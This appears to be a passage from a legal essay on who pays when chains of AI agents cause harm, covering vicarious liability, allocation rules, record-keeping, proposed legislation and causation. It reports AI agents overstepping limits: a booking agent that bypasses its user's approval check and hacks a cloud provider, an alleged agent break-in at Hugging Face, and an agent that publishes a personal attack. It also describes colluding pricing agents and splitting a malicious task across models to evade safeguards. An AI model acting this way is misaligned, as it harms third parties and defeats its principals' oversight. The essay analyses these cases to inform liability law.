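The absence of wages is the least serious of these problems, since the Restatement also makes employers liable for unpaid workers. Agents' lack of assets is arguably a reason to adopt the rule, because employees' inability to pay is one of the main reasons victims sue employers. But it weakens the argument that liability leads employers to manage their workers better. An employer can offer a careless worker a bonus or threaten dismissal, but as Kolt explains, such financial incentives do not readily work on AI agents. The operator can change its agent's permissions or stop using it, but only X can retrain it.

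Intention is harder to replace, because the employment ground normally excludes conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. A court could instead ask whether the logged steps served the assigned task, as Yao proposes. For authorised conduct, the Restatement already allows a claim against the principal if the conduct would have been wrongful had the principal done it, even if the agent committed no wrong of its own.

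Singapore's courts have treated the programmer's state of mind as the relevant one. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. One side argued that the other had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and upheld the trades. IMDA doubts that this approach would work for AI agents, because they may make choices that no programmer or user considered. Case A would also involve three sets of programmers, probably none of whom had thought about this warehouse.

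### When the principal is a consumer

A rule designed for employers could be very harsh on people who use AI agents at home. IMDA convened more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community to discuss liability for AI agents. They briefly considered agency law but focused on contract and tort. Most thought existing law could deal with many cases, though it might need adapting.

Their main example is a consumer called Alice, who tells her agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs her details from a cloud provider whose service is down, so it hacks into the provider's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom then suffer identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would have asked Alice first, but it expected her to be asleep and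 the class to fill up.

Under a strict employment analogy, Alice could owe everyone compensation, because the agent was trying to do the job she gave it. This seems unfair, since she asked for the check that would have prevented the harm. Yao's contractor rule would probably protect her, because she chose only the goal. For negligence, the working group suggested comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly.

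Being a consumer does not by itself excuse Alice, because a family that employs a nanny can be vicariously liable too. But the family meets the nanny, gives instructions in person and can monitor the work, whereas Alice bought a product from a company whose terms made her responsible for everything the product did. Supporters of the employer rule could limit it to people who use agents for business, which would still cover the warehouse operator.

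That limit would leave the cloud provider and its customers to seek compensation from someone else. The working group thought it possible that everyone in the example had taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail. It also discussed strict liability shared among the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer. Alice would not share that liability, because the group classed her as a user rather than a deployer. Some members worried that users would become careless if others always paid. Others worried that strict liability would treat careful firms the same as careless ones.

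### Control after several handovers

The operator's control also weakens with each handover. By the time the job reaches Z's agent, other agents may have split up the operator's instruction, reworded it and combined it with instructions the operator never saw. Mukherjee and Chang think the comparison with employment fails because of this loss of control and the AI's lack of legal status.

Supporters can reply that employers have never needed to know what each worker is doing to be liable. The head of a large company may be six levels of management away from the driver who causes a crash, and the company still pays. The operator also chooses to let an agent recruit others, and benefits from the cheaper or faster work. If more handovers meant less liability, firms would have a reason to add them. California law already prevents the operator and X from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't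 make either of them an employer.

The reply works better for X than for the operator. A company can find out who its drivers are, change their instructions and dismiss them. X can similarly limit which outside agents its own agent may call and require those agents to keep records. An operator that receives only the finished work may not be able to identify Z even after the stock is ruined. Yao relies on logs to show where the job went wrong, but accepts that delegation between agents will complicate the evidence. The firm that keeps the logs may also be the most likely to face a claim, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against it if records are missing.

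The operator's responsibility could therefore depend on what X's product let the operator see and stop. If the product listed each proposed subagent and the operator approved Y, holding the operator liable for Y's work would be much like holding an employer liable for a new recruit's. If the product added Y without telling anyone, X is the better candidate for liability. Some scholars would go further by presuming that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible, so that the customers would not have to prove who controlled what.

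## The view that chains of AI agents need allocation rules of their own

A presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent would be a new rule written for chains of agents. Its supporters doubt that courts can get the same result by extending employment or product law, because both usually start from a known worker or product that somebody chose.

According to Srinivasan, most proposals assume that a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it, a user directs it, and liability falls on one or more of the three. Case A doesn't fit this assumption, because X's agent picked Y's agent while the job was running, and Y's agent then picked Z's.

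Courts already deal with chains of firms. If a builder hires an electrician, the electrician hires an assistant, and the house burns down, courts work out who pays. But the people on a building site usually know who hired them, and somebody can inspect the wiring before anyone moves in. The combination in Case A might exist for only a few minutes and never occur again.

### Harm without a faulty part

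In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They cite Jones and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can give the hard but innocent-looking steps of a task to a well-guarded model and the easy but malicious steps to a weaker, more permissive one. Together the models do harm that neither could do alone. Both may be working as their makers specified, so an injured person may have no defect on which to base a product liability claim.

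The survey also covers cascades, in which one compromised agent spreads failure through a network of well-behaved ones. It claims cascades have "no proximate cause in the sense tort law requires". This is too strong, because an agent that accepts whatever other agents send it carries an obvious risk of passing on bad instructions. If Z carelessly released such an agent, a court could hold Z liable for the ruined stock even after several further steps. The claim is more convincing when no firm was careless, or when nobody can show which one was.

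### Who would owe what

| Proposed rule | What triggers it | Who owes the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | Agents from several firms cause harm, and no human approved the combination | That developer, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Joint and several liability | A court finds several parties liable | Each party owes the full amount and can seek contribution from the others |
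| Proportionate shares | A court finds several parties liable | Each party owes only its share of the fault |
| Responsibility fixed by role | A failure of a listed kind | The party that the rules make responsible for that kind of failure |
| Enterprise or sector-wide liability | Nobody can separate the contributions | The developer and the organisation using the AI, or a compensation fund |
| Contractual firebreak | An agent reaches a point that the contract specifies | The firm that accepted liability owes its contract partner for everything further down the chain |

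Srinivasan suggests the presumption as one option for legislators and does not say what evidence would rebut it. If X could escape liability by proving that it had been careful, the rule would be negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and the customers would get nothing from X when every firm had taken care. If X could escape only by proving that somebody else's agent caused the loss, it would pay whenever the cause could not be proved, which would give it a strong reason to keep good records.

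X might try to blame the operator for not stepping in. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this defense should fail if X's design prevented the operator from seeing what the subagents did, because the operator's inaction was then a foreseeable result of the design.

Legislators would also have to define "orchestrating agent". X's agent ran the job, but Y's subagent called Z's agent, so Y could count as the orchestrator of Z's work. The presumption might fall on X for the whole job, or on each firm for the work of any agent that its own agent called.

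*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, offers some experimental support for joint and several liability. It examines how jurors shift blame from an AI system to its user, who may be unable to pay. Under several liability, that shift reduces what the victim collects. The study proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI, noting that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some environmental harms. It also suggests that, contrary to what critics might expect, jurors are unlikely to invent fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, although mock jurors do not have a real victim in front of them.

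That proposal still requires a finding of negligence, and it would have to be extended to cover the developers of subagents. Z might owe the customers $1,000,000 after earning a few cents from the job.

Proportionate shares would spare Z that result, but a court would need to measure fault. Yao would rely on logs, and warns that without a way to measure fault, either victims go uncompensated or developers face claims they cannot predict. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, are more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can observe the relative contributions of people and AI systems that keep adapting to each other, so the parties would dispute substitutes such as logs and edit counts. Their example is royalties for creative work, but the same problem could arise with damages.

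A statute could avoid measurement by giving every firm in the chain an equal share, but firms could easily exploit this. If Y passed its work through a shell company with no assets, the chain would have four firms and Y's own share would fall from a third to a quarter.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) instead divides responsibility by role. The agent's provider is responsible if the agent exceeds its authority or lacks the required logs. The platform the agent uses is responsible for careless security, and the account holder is responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. This works well when one identifiable thing went wrong, but it does not settle Case A if all three agents stayed within their authority and only their combined actions were harmful.

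### Liability without separating the contributions

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts stop trying to determine each party's contribution when nobody can separate them. In safety-critical fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy AI. A firm would owe less if it could show good practice in risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight. For common but less serious harms, they suggest funds for particular sectors, modelled on the US vaccine injury programme, which uses a tax on vaccines to compensate people without requiring proof that a manufacturer was careless.

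The reduction for good practice brings back some of the problems of negligence. If X, Y, Z and the operator all qualified for it in Case A, the customers might have to bear the difference. A fund would avoid this only if legislators decided beforehand which firms had to pay into it.

Their argument is also mainly about how hard it is to separate a human user's contribution from an AI system's. The contributions of three firms' agents may be easier to separate, since the agents send each other messages that somebody could record.

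*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes corporate law as a model, because corporate law can hold a company liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. The law could treat a group of agents in a similar way. But a group of agents that worked together for a few minutes has no name or assets, unlike most companies, so someone would still have to decide which of the firms behind the agents should pay the group's debts.

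### Contracts that stop liability at one firm

Firms could settle part of this themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that liability follow the chain of contracts, much as it does with human subagents. Because long chains can leave nobody clearly accountable, the paper adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. In practice, the firm behind the agent would have to be the one to accept liability. Irreversible tasks would need stricter firebreaks.

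Suppose the contract in Case A puts a firebreak where X's agent hands work to Y's. If X accepts liability, the operator can collect from X without identifying Y or Z. Otherwise, X's agent must ask the operator to approve Y, which may move the risk back to the operator. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability, and against sending them so many requests that they stop reading them. For example, a night manager who receives forty requests per shift will probably approve them all.

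The same paper proposes that each agent post a bond before starting work. Whoever delegated the task could challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. If automatic checks didn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide it. If an error was found after that period, the agent's reputation score would fall, but its maker might owe nothing. In Case C the pump fails after two years, so the bond would probably no longer be held.

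Contracts also normally bind only the parties to them. X's promise would protect the operator, but the owners of the stock would still have to sue someone in tort. A firebreak is therefore most useful for deciding who bears the loss after the operator has compensated its customers.

### Records, identity and registration

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handover between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has already published conventions for recording what agents do. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete log is little use if nobody can tell who built the agents in it.

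*Who is the 'I' in AI* (2026) sets out one way to do this. A digital credential ties the agent to the human responsible for it. That person issues a second credential, which gives the agent certain permissions for a fixed period, and can cancel it early. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent should pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. In Case A, X's agent would hold a credential from the operator and give Y's agent a narrower one, and Y's agent would give Z's an even narrower one. After the loss, an investigator could follow the credentials from Z back to the operator.

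This would show who authorised whom, but not whether an instruction was careless. Finding the agent that caused a failure is also difficult, even with a full log. Some records would be less independent than they look. Tomašev and colleagues expect X to rely on Y's signed reports about Z's work, since X may have no access to Z, but Y could be a defendant in the same lawsuit.

Registration would let a regulator exclude providers that broke the rules. *Delegation Rights* adds that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond to be certified. Unlike records and identity, this would help ensure that a firm could pay.

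### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let people use agents of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts on large online platforms. The June draft (Office of Senator Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

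Under the draft, an agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of what it does for the user. It may not pass its authority to another firm's agent unless the user gives express and specific permission, which the user can withdraw. The other firm's agent then has the same duties. This would address the cause of Srinivasan's problem, because a human would have to authorise every handover between firms. It would also be less convenient, since Alice, whose agent books a class while she sleeps, would have to decide before going to bed which other firms' agents it could use.

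The draft's record-keeping duty would help users more than the people their agents injure. An agent must give the records to its user on request, but an injured outsider has no similar right. The draft also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete.

The draft bill also gives victims no claim for damages. The FTC would enforce the bill, could remove providers from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses when an agent acts without authority. State tort law would still apply unless it was inconsistent with the bill, so a victim might cite a breach of these duties as evidence of carelessness. Case A would probably fall outside the bill, because a warehouse job need not involve a large consumer platform.

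The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and faces the same January deadline as the others in Congress.

### NIST and Singapore

The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, 180 days to identify or write standards for agents' credentials, identities and records. NIST has already begun related work. It announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

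None of this work imposes a legal duty or allocates loss, but it could affect later lawsuits. If NIST publishes a standard for recording handovers and most firms adopt it, a court may treat a firm that ignored the standard as careless.

Singapore's IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call it the first governance framework designed explicitly for agentic systems, and the only one to acknowledge risks such as cascading errors and unintended coordination between agents. The framework is voluntary, so it cannot by itself make any firm pay.

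Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that voluntary frameworks will protect people adequately. They cite an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which AI agents in simulated markets settled on collusive prices. Rules in the agents' instructions had no measurable effect, while a system that logged violations and imposed sanctions reduced collusion. The experiment tested AI agents rather than the companies that run them, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies would respond to guidance.

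### Objections and replies

Detailed records and checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become "a luxury good" that poorer users go without. They would allow delegation with little overhead for routine tasks but require certain checks for tasks such as financial transactions or handling health data. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that the market may not provide these checks by itself because a firm that invests in monitoring pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the others its agents deal with.

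Privacy is harder to protect. If agents had handled the dosing in Case B, a record of each handover might contain the patient's medical history. In Case A, Y may not want X to know which supplier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. But a court would often need to read the instruction, because Z's agent could have carried out a foolish instruction perfectly. Legislators could instead make each firm keep its own full record and disclose it only under a court order.

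Open-source agents pose another problem, because anyone can run one without joining the scheme. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that participating agents refuse to deal with any subagent that lacks a credential. Refusal would stop an agent that asks for a service, but not one that breaks in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did at Hugging Face.

Refusing outsiders could also give whoever issues the credentials or runs the register too much power over which agents get to do business. Warner's draft reduces this danger by letting the FTC recognise several independent certification bodies. The draft also treats people who run their own agents as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register before using one on a large platform. The FTC could allow registration by self-attestation, however.

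Finally, legislators may be acting too early. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the bill's technical prerequisites are not yet in place. Google announced its protocol for connecting agents only in April 2025. The usual arrangement of agents could also change. Tomašev and colleagues expect markets in which agents bid for tasks and sometimes work together as equals. If no agent were in charge, a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent would be hard to apply.

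Srinivasan answers that if legislators wait, courts will have to improvise when the first serious harms occur. This is a better argument for requiring records than for choosing an allocation rule now. A legislature could see how the first cases turn out and then change who pays, but the victims in those cases would need records that firms had kept from the start.

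## Whether a later step breaks the chain of causation

Even with complete records, a court would have to decide how far back along the chain responsibility goes. The lab in Case B could admit that it was careless and that the patient would not have been hurt if it had never released its model, but still argue that it should not be liable because two other firms and a clinic came in between. English and American courts have used three main tests to decide the scope of liability in such cases.

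### Directness, kind of harm and risk

The oldest test is whether the harm followed directly from the careless act. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, causing a spark that lit petrol vapour and burned the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire. The English Court of Appeal made the firm that had chartered the ship pay anyway, because the fire followed directly from the workers' carelessness.

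The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected this test in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961). Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship that spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where the owner's men were welding. They stopped while their manager made inquiries, and resumed when he concluded that the oil was safe. About two days later, molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that Overseas Tankship could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage, so Overseas Tankship did not have to pay for it.

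The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. This rule usually gives the same result as the *Wagon Mound* test, but it requires the court to work out which dangers made the act careless.

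None of these tests limits how many steps can separate an act from the harm. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. It landed on a stall, and a bystander threw it away to protect himself. Another stallholder did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court still held Shepherd liable.

The tests have no maximum number of years either. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against a drug company that had sold its rights to the drug years before the injury. The previous Restatement listed lapse of time as a factor to consider, because more causes can contribute and proof gets harder. But under its commentary, no length of time is enough by itself to break the chain if the original carelessness clearly still played a substantial part. Legislatures set deadlines for claims, but a missed deadline is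 a separate defence.

### Free and deliberate acts

The best-known account of when a later step breaks the chain of causation comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that people trace harm back through events until they reach a human act that was free, deliberate and informed, and usually stop there. If a man drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire. But if a stranger sees the flames dying and pours petrol on them to burn the forest down, the stranger caused it.

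An act is not free in this sense if the person was escaping danger, as the two men in the market were, and it is not fully informed if the person did not know the relevant facts. Hart and Honoré thought that an extraordinary coincidence could also break the chain, such as a tree falling on a man just after someone has knocked him down.

On this account, most of the steps in the three cases would not break the chain. The software firm in Case B freely chose to fine-tune the lab's model, but if it did not know that this would make the model dangerous, it did not make an informed decision to hurt a patient. The same is true of the distilling firm and the clinic. Someone who altered the model in order to poison patients would break the chain, as the stranger with the petrol did.

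Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief took a diamond bracelet. The decorator was liable even though the theft was free and deliberate, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

### Acts that the defendant should have expected

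Courts have had most difficulty with cases in which the defendant gave other people a chance to do damage. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), a group of young offenders were on a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour. Their three supervising officers went to bed, and seven of the trainees escaped that night, took a yacht and hit another one moored nearby. The government argued that it could not be responsible for what the trainees chose to do. There had been no trial, so the House of Lords had to assume the facts. It held that, on those facts, the officers could owe the moored yacht's owners a duty of care.

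Lord Reid treated the case as one about causation. If every link after the careless act is inanimate, he said, the defendant is liable so long as the kind of damage was foreseeable. If one of the links is a human act, it breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". He illustrated the difference with a lottery ticket, whose buyer can foresee winning even though a win is not probable. On the assumed facts, trainees with criminal records on an island surrounded by boats were very likely to take a boat, and it did not matter that doing so was a crime.

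Weinrib wrote in *Causation, Care and Criminals* that this replacement of foreseeability with likelihood "cannot fail to startle", and pointed out that Lord Reid had relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts. The other judges did not need the test either, since the only question before them was whether there was a duty.

New York's highest court took a broader view of foreseeability in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980). Felix had dug up a street to lay a gas main and had put out little more than a single wooden barricade to keep traffic away from the workers. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, lost consciousness and drove into the site. The car hit a worker, Harold Derdiarian, and a kettle of liquid enamel at about 400 degrees Fahrenheit, and the enamel set him on fire. Felix blamed the driver. The court upheld the jury's verdict against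 Felix because a car entering the site was the danger that a proper barrier would have guarded against. Felix did not have to foresee the seizure or the burning enamel to be liable.

Courts in the state still follow this approach. An entry in the New York Appellate Digest states the test as whether the later act was "a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation" that the defendant's carelessness created.

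The chain did break in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). A London council broke a water main, and the water washed away soil from under Mrs Lamb's house. Her tenant moved out, and squatters then invaded the empty house twice, doing nearly £30,000 of damage. The judge who first heard the case found that squatters had been a foreseeable risk but not a likely one. The English Court of Appeal agreed that the council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage.

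Lord Denning reached that result without using Lord Reid's test, which he thought was too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. An escaped prisoner is very likely to steal a car, drive for miles and burgle a house, but Denning did not think the government should compensate the householder. The decorator, however, was liable even though a theft was never very likely. Denning also rejected foreseeability alone as the test, because defendants would have to pay for too much. He said that judges decide these cases on policy, and asked, "Whose job was it to do something to keep out the squatters?" He answered that it was Mrs Lamb's, because the council had no right to enter her house.

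American law also varies. The Restatement (Third) applies its ordinary risk test even when another person's act also caused the harm, so a later act does not end liability by itself. Mukherjee and Chang add that an unforeseeable, independent act by a third party will generally fall outside the limit of liability. Oklahoma law keeps superseding cause as a separate doctrine. The Tenth Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, summarised it as requiring that the later event be unforeseeable, completely independent of the original breach and the direct cause of the injury.

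Herbosch expects intervening acts to matter little in AI cases, because under the Restatement a firm can be liable for carelessly enabling someone else's carelessness. He also thinks a defence based on the deployer's mistakes would encourage developers to build systems that emphasise those mistakes instead of preventing harm. He acknowledges that the Restatement's acceptance of negligent enabling has critics, including John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who called it "unfortunate".

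### Can an AI agent's choice be an intervening act?

All of these later acts were human. When X's agent picks Y's subagent, it is unclear whether a court should treat that choice like a human decision, such as the trainees' decision to steal a yacht, or like a natural event, such as the breeze in the bracken.

One answer is that the agent's choice is just a result of what X did, because X built the agent to choose and that is how the product works. Hart and Honoré were writing about human beings, and the commentary on US agency law treats programs as the instruments of the people who use them. California's section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, fits this view. Yao reads the statute as a move away from "the fiction that autonomous AI action breaks the chain" of accountability.

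If courts accept this, only people and outside events can break the chain. X could not argue that its agent's choice of Y, or the choice Y's subagent then made, broke it. X could still point to careless decisions by staff at Y and Z, such as releasing an agent that ignores storage instructions. But foreseeable carelessness by a later firm seldom ends an earlier firm's liability, so X would usually have to pay alongside Y and Z.

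On the other view, the agent's choice is a new act that breaks the chain. Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI agents weaken the direct link between an action and a human decision. Mishcon de Reya raised the possibility that an AI tool's autonomous act could break the chain under English law, in which case the company that made the tool might not be liable.

Treating an AI agent's later act as breaking the chain of causation could leave the victim with nobody to sue. The yacht's owners could at least in theory have claimed against the trainees, but nobody can claim against an AI agent. This approach would also reward developers for controlling their agents less, as a rule based on control would.

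The final English legal statement on AI harms takes a position between the two. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the drafters accept that an autonomous act is close in substance to a human decision, but note that treating it as one may leave nobody to hold responsible. They conclude that the developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

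Whether the agents count as machinery or as people matters most for harms that are foreseeable but unlikely. Suppose X's tests showed that one in fifty jobs involving outside agents damaged some goods. If the agents count as machinery, an English court needs to find only that this kind of damage was foreseeable, and a 2% failure rate is ample proof. If the agents count as people and the court follows Lord Reid, the chain of causation holds only if their mistake was very likely. At 2% it was not, so the chain breaks and X pays nothing. The customers would lose because of how the agents were classified, regardless of how careful X was.

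Under the Restatement (Third), it would matter much less whether an outside agent's mistake counts as an act. If X should have guarded against such mistakes, they are among the risks that made X careless.

### The three cases with one fact changed

Suppose that in Case A the stock is frozen food, and X carelessly built an agent that does not pass on handling instructions when it delegates. Y's subagent never learns that the stock is frozen, so it asks for the cheapest available storage. Z's agent books a building with no cooling, and the food spoils. X should pay its part of the loss, because the danger of losing a handling instruction is that somebody further down the chain will treat the goods wrongly. It makes no difference that this happened after two handovers.

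Now suppose lightning burns the building down before the food thaws. X's carelessness is still a factual cause of the loss, since the food would otherwise have been somewhere else. But lightning was no more likely to hit that building than the correct one. The fire is a coincidence, like the falling tree, so X is not liable.

In Case B, suppose again that the software firm's ordinary fine-tuning erases the lab's training to refuse dangerous doses, but that the lab knew this could happen and carelessly did nothing to prevent it. The distilled model inherits the fault, and the patient gets an overdose. The chain of causation probably holds, because the software firm fine-tuned the model as the lab had invited everyone to do, nobody intended harm, and the refusals were meant to prevent such overdoses.

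Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that negligently fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, leading to a patient's misdiagnosis. Arguing against strict liability, he thinks the developer should not have to pay unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Case B differs because the lab knew about a specific weakness in its own product, while Ramakrishnan's developer has done nothing wrong. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the AI industry, that developers should never be liable for enabling others to misuse or wrongly modify their models.

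The result in Case B probably changes if an employee of the software firm deliberately trains the model to recommend lethal doses. Courts have generally protected manufacturers from this sort of claim. In *Port Auths of NY and NJ v Arcadian Corp*, the owner of the World Trade Center sued the makers of the fertiliser used in the 1993 bombing. It conceded that the fertiliser was not explosive until the terrorists added other substances, but alleged that the makers knew how easily people could do this. The makers won. In a similar suit over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the court held that the bomber's crime broke the chain of causation, according to WLF's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997). WLF is an advocacy group that had filed a brief arguing for that outcome.

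The English drafters give the example of a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will misuse knives. A stabbing is still the criminal's own decision. Freshfields explains that an AI developer could still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable, which helps the lab because its model has thousands of innocent uses.

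The case is harder if the distilling firm finds the missing refusals and sells the small model anyway to meet a deadline. That decision is free and informed, though the firm does not want anyone to get hurt. Under the risk test, the lab is probably still liable, because the patient suffers the harm whose risk made the lab's conduct careless. But American courts have disagreed about whether a later owner who discovers a defect and keeps quiet relieves the manufacturer of liability, and the lab would have a serious argument that it is not liable.

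For Case C, assume that the pump injures someone, and that the coding agent's developer knew from its tests that the agent often left out checks for impossible sensor readings. The library is a general tool for reading sensors. A sensor sticks, the software accepts the reading, and the pump keeps running. Libraries are meant to be reused, so it is not surprising that another agent copied this one. The two years matter only if somebody learned of the fault in the meantime.

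Suppose instead that the library draws waterfalls for video games, and the second agent borrowed its formula for the flow of water. The risk in leaving out a check was that a waterfall would look wrong on screen. An injury from a pump is a different kind of harm, so the developer of the first agent escapes liability. The firm whose agent used the video game formula in pump software would find it much harder to avoid liability.

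### How generally to describe the risk

The outcome in these cases depends on how one describes the risk, as lawyers have long known. In *Hines v. Morrow* (1921), a Texas railway had left a mudhole at a crossing. A man with a wooden leg came to help pull out a stuck car. The wooden leg sank into the mud, the tow rope caught his other leg, and that leg broke. Described in that detail, the injury is hard to call foreseeable. The man won his case against the railway after his lawyer described it more generally, telling the court that his client had been using the highway lawfully, had slipped into a hole that the railway had carelessly left, and had hurt himself getting out.

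The frozen food in Case A allows the same trick.

| Description of the risk | Would a careful firm have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An agent will do something that its maker does not expect | Yes, for almost any agent |
| Agents arranging storage will let perishable goods spoil | Probably |
| Y's subagent will ask only for cheap storage, and Z's agent will book a building with no cooling | Probably not |

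Claimants will prefer the first description. Every developer knows that agents sometimes behave unpredictably, so a developer that releases one has accepted that something will go wrong. Yao cites Anat Lior's argument that alignment failures, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers or users wanted, are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failures are not. Herbosch also thinks that foreseeing the category of harm is enough, and that firms can generally do this with present AI systems. It would be odd if a firm that knowingly sold an erratic agent could escape liability because of that erratic behavior.

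Defendants will prefer the third, because if "something will go wrong" is a sufficient description, a careless developer is liable for anything its agent does. Ramakrishnan stresses that the foreseeable range of modifications and misuses of a general-purpose model is "vast", which makes it hard for a developer to guard or insure against them. The problem is worse for users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user can foresee only some of them, such as the steps the task obviously requires.

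Yao objects instead that general foreseeability may show that a firm owed somebody a duty of care, but does not help a court divide the fault. X, Y and Z in Case A would all have known that agents were unpredictable.

*The Wagon Mound* and *Derdiarian* together suggest that a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm but not how it happens. In *Derdiarian*, the contractor was liable although nobody could have predicted how the car would come to leave the road. In *The Wagon Mound*, the company was not liable for the fire, although it should have known that spilled oil would do some damage. With AI agents, what is unpredictable is mostly how the harm happens. X therefore cannot escape liability because it failed to foresee which agents would misunderstand each other. The customers still have to prove that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and proving that agents are unpredictable is not enough.

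Yao describes an incident from February 2026, when a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to people and write a blog, and had not read the post before the agent published it. A harmful post about a real person is an obvious kind of harm to expect from an agent that can blog without review, even though nobody could have predicted that particular post. If the agent had emptied the man's bank account instead, its freedom to blog would do little to help a court decide whether that was foreseeable.

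This answer does not settle where one kind of harm ends and the next begins. The Restatement's commentary gives no rule for that and leaves it to judgment. Judges can differ widely on the same facts. At an earlier stage of *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting Corp*, one judge thought that Felix "could not have dreamed that Dickens [the driver] would appear out of the blue". The accident was extraordinary if described as a seizure and a flying kettle of enamel, but ordinary if described as a car hitting a worker at a badly guarded roadworks.

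The Restatement's rule somewhat limits how courts can describe the risk, because the claimant must first identify what the defendant should have done differently. Some precautions, such as testing a model's doses, guard against one kind of harm, while others guard against almost any harm. A firm that lets an experimental agent out of a closed test environment removes the barrier between the agent and every computer it can reach, so a much wider range of harms falls within the risk. Courts will probably also describe the risk broadly when a developer skips other general precautions, such as human approval or a way to stop the agent.

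### Rulings that would settle the dispute

A jury verdict would probably not settle much. In New York, judges normally leave scope of liability to whoever decides the facts, because what is foreseeable "may be the subject of varying inferences", as courts there have put it. One jury could find that a developer should have expected its agent to spoil food, and the next could find the opposite about the same agent. To settle the question, an appeal court would have to rule, as a matter of law, whether evidence that agents are generally unpredictable is enough for a case to reach a jury, or whether the claimant needs evidence about the particular kind of harm.

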